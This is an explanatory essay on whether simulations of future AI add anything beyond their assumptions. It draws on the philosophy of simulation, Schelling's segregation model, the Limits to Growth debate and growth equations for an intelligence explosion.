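# Predicting what an AI will become: design parameters, simulations and their assumptions

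## The claim and the terms it needs

Forecasting advanced AI means estimating, before an AI system exists, what it will be able to do, how it will behave and when somebody will build it. Some of this work starts from the plans for a single system, including its size, the data its builders will use and the amount of computing power it will need. Other work starts from the industry as a whole and simulates its growth to estimate when AI will pass a given threshold. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that forecasting models increasingly shape expectations about AI and investment in it.

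A common objection is that a simulation of future AI tells us only what was assumed in building it. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with a clarification from January 2026, compares AI forecasts to the budget for a new railway. Supporters and opponents each adjust the number of people who will give up their cars, and each side ends up with a spreadsheet that supports it. The post argues that putting invented numbers through a model does not turn them into evidence, which it sums up as "Garbage in, garbage out." Its main example is the models behind AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, but it is aimed at improvised models and arguments by storytelling in general. In reply to a critic, the author grants that a new model with no consensus behind it can still be good, so the objection is to unsupported assumptions rather than to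 simulation itself.

### A savings account as a small simulation

A saver puts £1,000 into an account that pays 5 per cent a year and leaves it there for twenty years. A model that multiplies the balance by 1.05 twenty times gives £2,653. The deposit, the interest rate and the number of years are *inputs*, the numbers that go into the model, whether measured or guessed. The rule that interest earns further interest is the *functional form*, the shape of the equation that links the inputs to the result. The final balance is the *output*.

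If the rate rises to 7 per cent, the output becomes £3,870. If the rate stays at 5 per cent but the bank pays interest only on the original deposit, the output falls to £2,000. The second change is easier to overlook because every number the saver typed in is still correct.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the general case as an equation:

$$y = S(M, \theta, x, u)$$

Here S is the simulator, M the structure of the model, θ its parameters, x the starting conditions, u any intervention and y the observations to expect. For the savings account, M is the compounding rule, θ the interest rate and x the deposit, while a withdrawal halfway through would be an example of u. The output is what we should observe if the structure and all the numbers are right. The paper recommends carrying uncertainty through the simulator, so that the output is a spread of outcomes instead of a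 single figure. This is good practice, but it doesn't answer the objection. A saver who tries every rate from 3 to 7 per cent gets balances from £1,806 to £3,870, but the saver still chose the range of rates.

The account also shows how a forecast differs from a scenario. A *forecast* gives the probability of an outcome, such as an 80 per cent chance that the balance will end up between £2,200 and £3,300. A *scenario* describes one possible future in detail, and that future need not be the most likely one. Suppose that after five years the saver loses a job and withdraws half the money, and that the bank then cuts its rate to 1 per cent. The account ends with about £741. This scenario can be worth planning for even if it is improbable, and pointing out that it is improbable does not refute it.

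### Three readings of the claim

As a point of logic, the claim is that a simulation's outputs follow from its inputs and equations. This is true of every simulation, apart from programming errors and rounding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives a narrow definition of a simulation as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. Philosophers who defend simulation readily accept the claim. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, holds that simulations are arguments. Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, agrees that a simulation model contains no information about the world beyond what its assumptions imply. The result of an engineer's calculation of the load on a bridge also follows from its inputs and equations, and people don't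 consider that a flaw in the calculation.

The claim becomes controversial when it means that nobody can *learn* anything new from the outputs. Our saver may know the deposit, the rate and the compounding rule and still not know that the balance doubles during the fifteenth year. Parker calls this kind of knowledge "psychologically new". It was implicit in what the person already knew, as a body mass index is implicit in a height and a weight. Parker reserves "genuinely new" for knowledge that the person's earlier information did not warrant, and argues that simulations can supply this too. Someone who reads tomorrow's temperature in a weather forecast, for example, usually doesn't have the observations or know the physics that went into it.

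According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Emily Parke argues that even modellers can get surprising results, because they cannot work out every consequence of their equations in their heads and often did not write all of the code. The economist Herbert Simon had argued similarly decades earlier that people seldom see everything their premises imply.

There is also a dispute about *support*, more serious for AI, over the claim that outputs deserve no more confidence than inputs. This is false as a general rule, because a loose conclusion can be safer than the exact figures that led to it. A saver who doubts that the bank will pay exactly 5 per cent can still be confident that the money will double within twenty years, because any steady rate above 3.6 per cent is enough. But a conclusion can also be much less safe than the assumptions behind it. If it needs ten independent assumptions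 to hold, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten hold is about 35 per cent.

Support can also come from outside the assumptions. Parker imagines a meteorologist who did not build the forecasting system and lacks much of the specialist knowledge inside it, but knows that it has almost always predicted the city's summer highs to within a few degrees. That record justifies trust in the next forecast, whatever one thinks of each equation. Engineers call this comparison with observed data *validation* and distinguish it from *verification*, which checks that the program solves its own equations properly. A verified program could still give the saver the wrong interest if its assumptions were wrong.

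Parker concedes that the meteorologist's position is unusual. Scientists often have no data to test a simulation against, because the events are remote or the conditions are unlike any so far. AI forecasting is in roughly this situation. Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks forecasts whose target dates have passed, which it would need to measure accuracy, and that its influential models lack independent validation.

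Evidence for the gravest predictions is scarce partly by choice. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that nobody should test by experiment whether AI would cause human extinction unless they are already confident that it would not. Even gathering indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real. The paper takes this as a reason to look for relevant theoretical models. That is understandable, but it means people rely most heavily on models for questions where the models are hardest to check.

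### Two prediction problems

People who argue about predicting AI often confuse two tasks that require different evidence. One is to predict a single AI system from its *design parameters*, the things its builders choose before training. The other is to predict the course of AI development with a *forecasting model*, a set of equations or a program that represents how AI develops.

The builders of an AI system set up a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, rather than writing the system's abilities line by line. In *training*, a program changes those numbers little by little until the network does better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The design parameters include the size of the network, the data, the training method and the *compute*, a word Sarma and colleagues use for the processing power, hardware and capacity needed to develop and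 run AI systems. Predicting from design means inferring from these choices what the trained system will be able to do and how it will behave. Builders can check such a prediction fairly soon by training the system and testing it.

A forecasting model has to represent investment, the supply of chips and the pace of research as well as the machines themselves, and it may have to run for years past the last observation. It usually also contains some rule that turns compute or research effort into ability, so errors in our understanding of single systems carry over into the forecast. Predicting a single system doesn't depend on forecasting the industry in the same way. An engineer might predict next year's system very well without knowing what the industry will look like in ten years.

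Forecasters also have to decide what the output should measure. One popular measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the AI takes. A system with a time horizon of two hours at 50 per cent success completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure lets forecasters compare very different AI systems on one scale, but it depends on the choice of tasks. *Beware of non evidence based argumentation* objects that the best-known set, from the evaluation group METR, covers a limited domain and includes many tasks unlike real programming work.

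Another choice is the threshold. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which two similar-sounding thresholds had very different median dates: 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Many forecasts are about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a 1965 passage quoted on organism.earth, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than any person at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

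Good proposed a functional form but no inputs. Ability feeds back into the making of more ability, much as interest earns interest in a savings account, but in the passage he doesn't give the rate or say whether each round of improvement would be as easy as the one before. Anyone who turns his idea into a forecasting model has to supply both, and the objection about assumptions applies to these additions.

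### The claim in the debate about AI risk

People use the objection in current arguments about whether AI endangers humanity. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, maps the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, using interviews with scientists, executives and writers from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks on AI risk into conclusions and premises, and a third compared the results and produced the final version. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

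Of the conclusions the study extracted, 209 concern existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or does comparable harm. The researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones that contradict them, then looked for the premises where each disagreement begins. About 40 per cent of these root disagreements concern causes, about 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent facts and only 11 per cent values. The speakers mostly agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about what will happen and why.

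One entry in the study's catalogue of optimistic arguments is nearly identical to the objection: "X-risk scenarios rely on ungrounded simple models and computational irreducibility". (A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its result is to run it.) As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct the argument, extinction scenarios are implausible because they assume that AI development follows a simple, predictable course. The argument's premises are that real AI techniques do not produce sudden exponential self-improvement, and that complex systems tend to diversify instead of converging on one outcome.

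This is a minority argument, with three chains of reasoning from two speakers. The most common optimistic argument about the speed of AI progress, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, has ten chains from ten speakers. But the count may miss other forms of the objection, because the study sorts disagreements into five types of premise and none covers doubts about whether a prediction deserves belief at all. The language models labelled a few disputes as doubts of this kind, and the researchers reassigned them by hand. They reclassified two as disagreements about values: one between the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether the argument for extinction risk is coherent and open to refutation, and one between the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom over whether it makes sense to assign probabilities here.

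Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and Koçak and colleagues do not judge whether anybody's argument is sound. The argument about simple models does have a weakness in its steps. Its objection to extinction scenarios is that they rely on an ungrounded picture of how AI develops, but it also relies on assumptions about the future of AI, namely that present techniques cannot improve themselves suddenly and that complex systems spread out in many directions. These assumptions may be better, but showing that would take evidence about AI systems, not just the observation that the other side's conclusions follow from its premises.

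## What a simulation adds to its assumptions

The complaint that a computer only returns what people put into it is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In Note G, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do. But she also predicted that putting formulae into a form the engine could handle would throw "new lights" on the subjects behind them. Libarynth's *the analytical engine* page reproduces this part of the note.

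The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him because he made hasty assumptions, such as that two voltages were equal, and forgot them before he saw the result. But he also thought the claim rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are prone, that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that were true, nobody would gain anything by working out the consequences.

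Surprise is weak evidence, though, because a simulation with a false premise can surprise its author as easily as one with true premises. Turing's surprises came partly from bad guesses.

### Simon's two replies

Herbert Simon holds in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996; first edition 1969) that a simulation can tell us things we do not already know. He also accepts two statements he had often heard: a simulation is no better than the assumptions built into it, and a computer can do only what somebody programmed it to do.

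Simon's easier reply is that correct premises can have consequences that nobody can see. He writes that "all correct reasoning is a grand system of tautologies", but that only God can make direct use of that fact. In his example, meteorologists know the equations for the air at any one spot, but they need a computer to forecast the weather because a vast number of variables interact from a complicated starting state.

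A simulation therefore adds more when the consequences of its assumptions are harder to work out by other means, and sometimes it adds nothing. After the Second World War, the economist A. W. Phillips built the Moniac, a machine that imitated a national economy with flows of liquid. Simon thought it useful for teaching, but economists could readily get everything it gave them from a few simple equations.

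The weather example assumes that we know the laws. Simon's other reply concerns systems whose inner workings we understand poorly, which is closer to the situation in AI. He argues that we seldom want to predict a system in every detail, and that we need to understand only the parts of its inner structure that affect the few properties we care about. For example, chemists knew a great deal about how matter behaves before anyone had a theory of atoms.

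Simon illustrates this with a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann studied, how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. Suppose that a part gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time. An engineer wires up three of them and takes the majority answer. The majority is right if all three parts are right, or if exactly two are:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

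The answer is still 97.2 per cent whether the parts are relays, transistors or nerve cells. The engineer needs to know only that each part is 90 per cent reliable and that the parts fail independently, not the physics of how they work. If all three parts fail together whenever the room gets hot, taking a majority gains nothing. So a simulation can leave out a system's inner detail only if the modeller has correctly judged which details matter.

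Simon explains when that judgement breaks down. A bridge in ordinary use behaves simply as a level surface, and we discover the properties of its materials only when somebody overloads it. More generally, he says that we learn what a system has to do by watching it in an easy environment, and begin to learn what it is made of when the environment taxes it. A simplified model that worked well under ordinary conditions may therefore fail when conditions become extreme, as they are in forecasts of AI far beyond today's.

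Simon also writes that the engineers who developed time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, had only fragments of theory for predicting a system's performance from its design. Most of their predictions were "startlingly inaccurate", and they made progress by building the systems and watching what happened.

### An argument carried out by machine

Beisbart's view that simulations are arguments makes Simon's easier reply exact. Beisbart takes a pendulum and a simple program that moves it forward in small steps of time:

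$$\varphi_{j} = \varphi_{j-1} + \Delta t \, V_{j-1}$$

$$V_{j} = V_{j-1} + \Delta t \, f(\varphi_{j-1}, V_{j-1}, t_{j-1})$$

Here φ is the angle of the pendulum, V the rate at which the angle changes, Δt the length of a time step and f the acceleration that the forces produce. For a frictionless pendulum one metre long, f is −9.8 sin φ. If the pendulum is released from rest at 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, and each time step is a tenth of a second, the first step leaves the angle at 0.1 and changes V to −0.098. The second step reduces the angle to 0.090.

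In Beisbart's reconstruction, the starting angle and speed and each stepping rule are premises, and the list of later angles is the conclusion. A person could in principle work through the same argument with a pencil, though this is seldom practical. The run establishes only that if the premises hold, so does the conclusion, to within rounding error.

This fits both the logical reading of the claim about assumptions and the fact that people learn from simulations. Beisbart claims much less about whether a simulation's conclusion is supported. A scientist may assert the conclusion outright only after arguing that the premises are true of the real system, and he deliberately leaves that argument out of his account. He also denies that simulations get their authority from being a kind of experiment, because an experimenter observes the system being studied, while someone who simulates a fluid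 observes only a computer.

A simulation's output also depends on choices in the program that the theory behind it does not dictate. A real frictionless pendulum swings back to the angle it started from. In the program above, which uses a time step of a tenth of a second, the pendulum returns after one full swing to an angle more than two and a half times too large. With a step of a hundredth of a second, the angle is about 10 per cent too large. The time step ruined the first run, though few people would think to list it among their assumptions about pendulums.

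The philosopher Eric Winsberg's account centres on these choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes reasoning in simulation as "downward, motley and autonomous". It is downward because modellers usually start from an accepted theory. It is motley because the results also depend on approximations, programming tricks, hardware and laborious calibration. It is autonomous because people use simulations where data are sparse, so they cannot justify the results just by comparing them with observations. Some of the choices contradict what the modellers believe. Beisbart mentions fluid simulations that include an "eddy viscosity". Nobody thinks it exists, but the calculation can go wrong without it.

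Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, doubt that any of this is new. Scientists who work with pencil and paper also idealise, approximate and add elements that their theory doesn't supply. Frigg and Reiss also argue that building a simulation in Winsberg's way doesn't justify trusting it. Real-business-cycle models in economics, for example, start from a theory, do more than summarise data, and contain many approximations, but economists do not generally regard the models' results as reliable.

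Frigg and Reiss prefer to keep verification and validation separate. They argue that verification, which checks the computer's solution, is a matter for mathematics, while validation, which checks the equations against the world, is a task for every scientific model. Winsberg replies that in practice modellers often cannot separate the two. They can check only whether the equations and the calculation together match known facts, and a mistake in one may cancel a mistake in the other. Frigg and Reiss concede that this is a real difficulty. If a simulation fails, its builders don't know which part to blame, and if it succeeds they don't know why, so using it on a new kind of case is risky.

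They disagree about what is new to philosophy. Winsberg says the combination of all three features is new, and Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, also argues that simulation raises new questions about knowledge and method. The point they share matters more when deciding whether to believe a forecast. The pendulum simulation can go wrong in its time step, but modellers can use Newton's laws to correct it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Parker objects that Winsberg's account fits physics better than the social sciences, where modellers often have no established theory to start from. People who build models to forecast AI also lack such a theory, so they must find support for their models elsewhere.

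### Mild preferences and a divided board

A well-known simulation from the social sciences shows that a few rules can have many consequences, though these may settle little about a real place. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) put members of two groups on a board and let them move according to who their neighbours were. Under the original rule, as described in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, a household wants at least half of the eight squares around it to hold households of its own colour, and has no other preference.

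The process is small enough to follow by hand. Ten X households and ten O households live on a board of 25 squares, leaving five empty. A household is content if at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind, ignoring empty squares. Households take turns row by row, starting at the top left, and any discontented household moves to the first empty square where it would be content.

```
  Start            End

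. O X O X       O O . X X
O X O X .       O O O X X
X O . O X       O O O X X
. X O X O       . . O X X
X O X O .       . O . X X
```

At the start, fourteen of the twenty households are content. The X in the middle of the top row is not, because only two of its five neighbours are X. It moves to the empty square at the end of the second row, where three of its five neighbours are X. Its departure leaves the O on its right with one O among four neighbours, so that O moves to the top left corner. This in turn leaves the X in the second row with one X neighbour, where before it had two among six, and it moves away as well.

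After eleven moves everyone is content, and the two groups live on opposite sides of the board. The average share of a household's neighbours who belong to its own group has risen from 46 to 86 per cent, although no household asked for more than half. Ten households moved, and six of them were content until another household's move changed their surroundings.

Twenty households on one starting board prove little, but later work found the effect surprisingly robust. Pancs and Vriend (2003) gave every household a strict preference for perfect integration and still got segregation. Zhang (2011), in *Tipping and Residential Segregation*, also assumed that everybody prefers a mixed neighbourhood, and found complete segregation almost all of the time. Zhang argues that small disturbances are more likely to tip a mixed board into a new pattern than to tip a segregated one, so a mixed board keeps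 changing until it happens to segregate, and then it tends to stay that way.

People did learn something from Schelling's model. It shows that a city can be divided even if its residents don't want to live apart, so we can't safely infer that wish from the division, as it was natural to do before Schelling. The model needs no data about any city to show this, because a single counterexample is enough to defeat an inference. Schelling himself drew the general lesson that we usually cannot infer individual motives from the pattern of the whole.

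The causes of segregation in a real city such as Chicago are a separate question, and sources disagree about whether the model helps answer it. Schelling's paper opens by listing other causes, including the practices of organisations, and restricts itself to individual choice. *Understanding the social context* reports that simulations with fairly simple preferences can reproduce complicated patterns in real cities, and that surveys of preferences support the role of social distance. A note on *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America arose.

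The resemblance between the maps doesn't show which explanation is right, because the final picture could have looked the same if landlords and lenders had refused to let one group into half of the board. Surveys are better evidence because they check an assumption independently of the result. But even a perfect survey would show only that the mechanism could have operated, and a historian would still have to find out how much exclusion had already contributed to the segregation.

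### A simulation of the whole world

Schelling claimed little about any particular place, but the builders of another simulation from the same years drew conclusions about the future of the whole world. Their critics made the objection about assumptions famous. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described his simulation in *World Dynamics* (1971). An MIT team that included Donella and Dennis Meadows developed it into a larger one called World3 and presented the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The book appeared at a time of concern about rapid population growth and pollution, as Nordhaus (1992) recalls, and rising oil prices soon brought it more readers. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* puts its sales at 10 million copies.

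Both simulations follow population, capital, agriculture, natural resources and pollution through time. At each step the program works out how fast each quantity is changing and updates it, much as the pendulum program updates the angle. Forrester calculated births, for example, roughly like this:

$$\text{births per year} = P \times b \times m_{\text{food}} \times m_{\text{living standard}} \times m_{\text{crowding}} \times m_{\text{pollution}}$$

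P is the population and b is a normal birth rate. Each m is a multiplier that equals 1 under the conditions of 1970 and rises or falls as conditions change. If food shortages and pollution would each cut births by 10 per cent on their own, their multipliers are both 0.9 and births fall by 19 per cent. Forrester had to choose the shape of the curve relating each multiplier to conditions, often far outside the range anyone had observed.

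The quantities also affect one another in loops. Factories produce the means to build more factories, so industry grows exponentially. But factories also use up resources. As the best deposits run out, industry must put more of its capital into extracting the rest, which leaves less for replacing worn-out factories. Delays make such problems worse. *Limits of Growth*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, which take about fifteen years to rise from sea level to the stratosphere and then destroy ozone for about a century. By the time people notice such damage, past emissions are already bound to cause more.

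In the book's "standard run", which assumes no major policy change, industry declines as resources dwindle. Food and medical supplies fall next, and then population. *Malthus With a Computer, 2010* (Climate & Capitalism, 2010) quotes the book's authors as expecting "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity".

The team also tried more hopeful inputs. In one run, described in a 1972 news story reprinted in Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976), they doubled the resources and let recycling cut demand for them to a quarter. This helped little, because pollution ended growth instead.

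### "Malthus in, Malthus out"

Many economists scorned *The Limits to Growth*. According to an online history of the book, which has the same title, Wilfred Beckerman called it "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense", and several Columbia University economists told readers of the *New York Times* that it was a rediscovery of "Garbage In, Garbage Out".

The more specific charge was "Malthus in, Malthus out". Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Julien and Freeman (1974), in *Malthus in, Malthus out?*, object that World3's structure is too rigid and contains too many constants, that some of its data are poor, and that it neglects changes in human values. They single out the assumptions that population and capital grow exponentially at a steady rate and that the processes that could restrain this growth act only after very long delays. On a finite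 planet, those two assumptions make a collapse hard to avoid.

The charge is a little unfair as a description of the equations. Malthus kept his rates of growth constant, as the encyclopedia article points out, whereas in World3 they respond to food, pollution and much else. A better way to test the charge is to change the assumptions and see whether the model still collapses, and several critics did this.

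Robert Boyd, in *World Dynamics: A Note* (1972), added technology to Forrester's simulation as another quantity that could grow. He assumed, as a technological optimist would, that it would raise food production, reduce pollution and save resources. The collapse disappeared and living standards kept rising. Boyd concluded that the simulation could not settle the argument between pessimists and optimists, because each side could make it produce the future they expected.

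The economist William Nordhaus made a broader criticism in *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973), which was that Forrester had not tested the relationships in his model against evidence. Nordhaus objected that population in the simulation grows faster as people become better off, because they eat better and fewer of them die, whereas population generally grows more slowly in richer countries. Forrester had also left out continuing technical progress and producers' ability to switch to other materials when one becomes scarce. When Nordhaus changed the assumptions about population, technology or substitution, the simulated future changed dramatically.

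The most thorough critique came from thirteen specialists in different disciplines at the University of Sussex. *Sussex 1. Malthus with a computer* (Freeman, 1973) opened their series of papers in the journal *Futures*. Their book, *Models of Doom*, is the most carefully argued rebuttal, according to American Scientist. The MIT team had mostly modelled technological progress as single large improvements. In their own runs, the Sussex researchers let technology improve the supply of resources and the control of pollution a little every year, which postponed the collapse indefinitely.

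It may seem odd that a small yearly improvement should achieve what doubling the world's resources could not. The arithmetic of a single resource shows why. Let R be the number of years that the resource would last at today's rate of use, and let use grow at a rate r. The resource then runs out after T years, where

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + rR)}{r}$$

A resource with 250 years' supply at today's rate of use lasts 60 years if use grows at 4 per cent a year. Doubling the supply extends that to 76 years. Doubling the supply and cutting demand to a quarter makes the resource eight times as plentiful relative to demand, but it still lasts only 110 years. If industry instead grows at 4 per cent a year while the amount of the resource needed for each product falls by 5 per cent a year, total use shrinks by about 1 per cent a year. All future use then adds up to about 100 years' worth at today's rate,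 so the supply never runs out.

A modeller who tried larger and larger values of R would still have found the collapse, because the assumption that mattered was in the functional form, which did not allow for continuing improvement.

### What the authors replied

According to the story in Creative Computing, critics said that the equations for the biological effects of pollution rested largely on opinion. Dennis Meadows replied by pointing out that the simulation matched actual trends from 1900 to 1970.

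Forrester and his colleagues replied at length in *Policy Sciences*, arguing that Nordhaus had misread the population equations. He had taken the effect of one influence with the others held fixed, and compared it with figures for real countries, where food, crowding and much else differ at the same time. They said the simulation as a whole was consistent with the evidence on population. This is a fair point about how to test an equation with several multipliers, but it doesn't answer his objection that the simulation left out technical progress.

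The Meadows team replied to the Sussex group that technology costs money, takes time and has side effects, so nobody should add endless improvement to a simulation without accounting for these. They also insisted that their runs showed how the world system tends to behave and were not predictions for any given year.

Boyd, Nordhaus and the Sussex group showed that the collapse depended on assumptions that a reasonable person could reject. They did not show that there would be no collapse, because their own runs depended just as heavily on assumptions. Runs that assumed steady technical progress produced steady growth. But the exchange did narrow the disagreement, from whether the world was finite to whether resource saving and pollution control can improve faster than the economy grows, at what cost and for how long. People can collect evidence on these questions.

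### Fifty years of data

Several researchers have since compared the runs with what happened. Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, found in 2008 that data for 1970 to 2000 followed the standard run more closely than a run with extensive new technology or one in which societies deliberately stabilise their population and industry. This is some evidence for the simulation, because it forecast trends decades ahead and would have failed the comparison if its growth rates had been badly wrong.

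It is much weaker evidence about the collapse, which comes later in the standard run. Until the turning point the runs mostly show growth, which many different equations can reproduce. In the savings account example from the first section, the saver who will lose a job after five years and the saver who will keep one have identical balances until then, so five years of perfect agreement with the bank's records cannot show which saver we are looking at. Meadows's appeal to the trends of 1900 to 1970 had the same weakness, and was weaker still because the team already knew those trends when it built the simulation.

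Later studies have the same problem. In a 2023 paper, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the inputs of World3 to fit recent data better. The peaks became somewhat higher and later, but the simulation still ended in collapse. Because they kept the original equations, their result does not rebut critics who think the equations themselves cause the collapse.

Gaya Herrington's 2021 comparison used four runs from a later version of World3, two of which fitted the data best. One starts with twice the original resources and ends in collapse as pollution mounts. In the other, rapid technical progress leads to a much gentler decline. The two runs had not yet diverged enough to tell which fitted better. The difference between them is roughly what Meadows and the Sussex group argued about in 1973.

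## How the form of an equation can settle the forecast

We can't always use past data to choose between forecasts of self-improving AI, just as we couldn't use them to choose between the two World3 runs. Many of these forecasts use one short equation to represent Good's idea that machines could design better machines. A small change to the equation's exponent can switch the forecast from one where each doubling of ability takes longer than the last to one where ability becomes infinite on a particular date.

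### An exponent close to one

Let A be the ability of AI systems and t be time. The equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The left side is the speed at which ability, A, grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly present ability feeds back into further growth. If r is 0, there is no feedback, and A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of growth, so A grows exponentially, as with compound interest. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed of growth.

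The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent forecasting models get this equation from economics. They start from semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 and which treats technology as something researchers produce:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ the productivity of each one. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers get about one and a half times as much done. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas becoming harder to find once people have used up the easy ones.

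To apply this to AI, modellers let A measure the efficiency of AI software and suppose that AI systems do all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so a stock of computing power C supplies an amount of labour L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

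If C stays fixed, this reduces to the first equation, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6, r is 0.9 when β is 0.7 and 1.1 when β is 0.5. Ord points out that this is strictly a model of increasing AI labour, not of greater intelligence.

Suppose that k is 1 per year and A starts at 1. For r = 1 the solution is A = e^t, and for any other r it is

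$$A(t) = \left[1 + (1-r)t\right]^{1/(1-r)}$$

| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | 2.59 | 58 | 613 | 1,024 |
| r = 1.0 | 2.72 | 148 | 8,103 | about 22,000 |
| r = 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | 10 billion | infinite |

After one year the highest figure is only 11 per cent above the lowest. The curves are even harder to tell apart in practice, because nobody knows k either. If k is 1.11 instead of 1, the r = 0.9 curve reaches 2.87 after one year, the same as the r = 1.1 curve, but only about 1,760 after ten years. Early data barely separate these curves, although the gap between their forecasts eventually grows without limit.

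The infinite entry is a *finite-time singularity*, a date at which the equation's output becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. The usual view is that the equation may describe part of the rise well but must fail before that date.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the two sides of the border with a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If each needs only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. The border lies where each doubling needs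 exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

Nobody has measured which side of the border AI research is on. Eth and Davidson define a different r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far, which also equals 1 at the border. Allowing for fixed hardware, their best guess is that r is between 0.5 and 2. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also reports estimates on both sides of 1, and warns that they rely on poor data on research effort.

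### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation with A^r, everything that grows faster than exponentially reaches a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of that equation. He replaces kA^r with any function f(A) and asks how long A takes to become infinite. Where ability is growing at speed f(A), it takes a time dA/f(A) to climb a small extra amount dA. The whole climb from the starting level A₀ therefore takes

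$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If f(A) is positive for every A from the starting value up and this total is finite, there is a singularity at t*. For f(A) = A^1.1, starting from A = 1, the total is 10 years, which matches the table. For f(A) = A, the total is infinite.

It is also infinite for f(A) = A log A, and yet this function produces *superexponential* growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential curve. If A starts at 2, then

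$$A(t) = 2^{e^t}$$

After one year A is 6.6. After ten years it has more than 6,600 digits but is still finite. Ord thinks this form could arise if each AI researcher's productivity grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues. He admits that such functions occupy a narrow range. Squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back, and slightly stronger diminishing returns would make growth slower than exponential.

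Ord's other result greatly widens the zone. The pendulum in the previous section moved smoothly, and the program used time steps only to calculate its motion. AI development does happen in steps, because developers train a system, use it to help build the next one, and then start again, so a smooth equation for it is artificial. Ord calls the length of one cycle the *generation time*.

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the smooth equation makes A infinite after one year. If improvements arrive only once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is extremely fast, but a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity, whatever function we choose, so a singularity requires infinitely many steps in a finite time.

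Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit. The size of each improvement hardly matters. Adding 1 to A in every generation would be enough if the generations shortened quickly enough.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI systems take over the work of doubling computer speeds and the first doubling takes 2 years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 4 years in total. If the nth doubling instead took 2/n years, the steps would last 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ years, and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total has no limit. The first thousand take about 15 years and the first million about 29.

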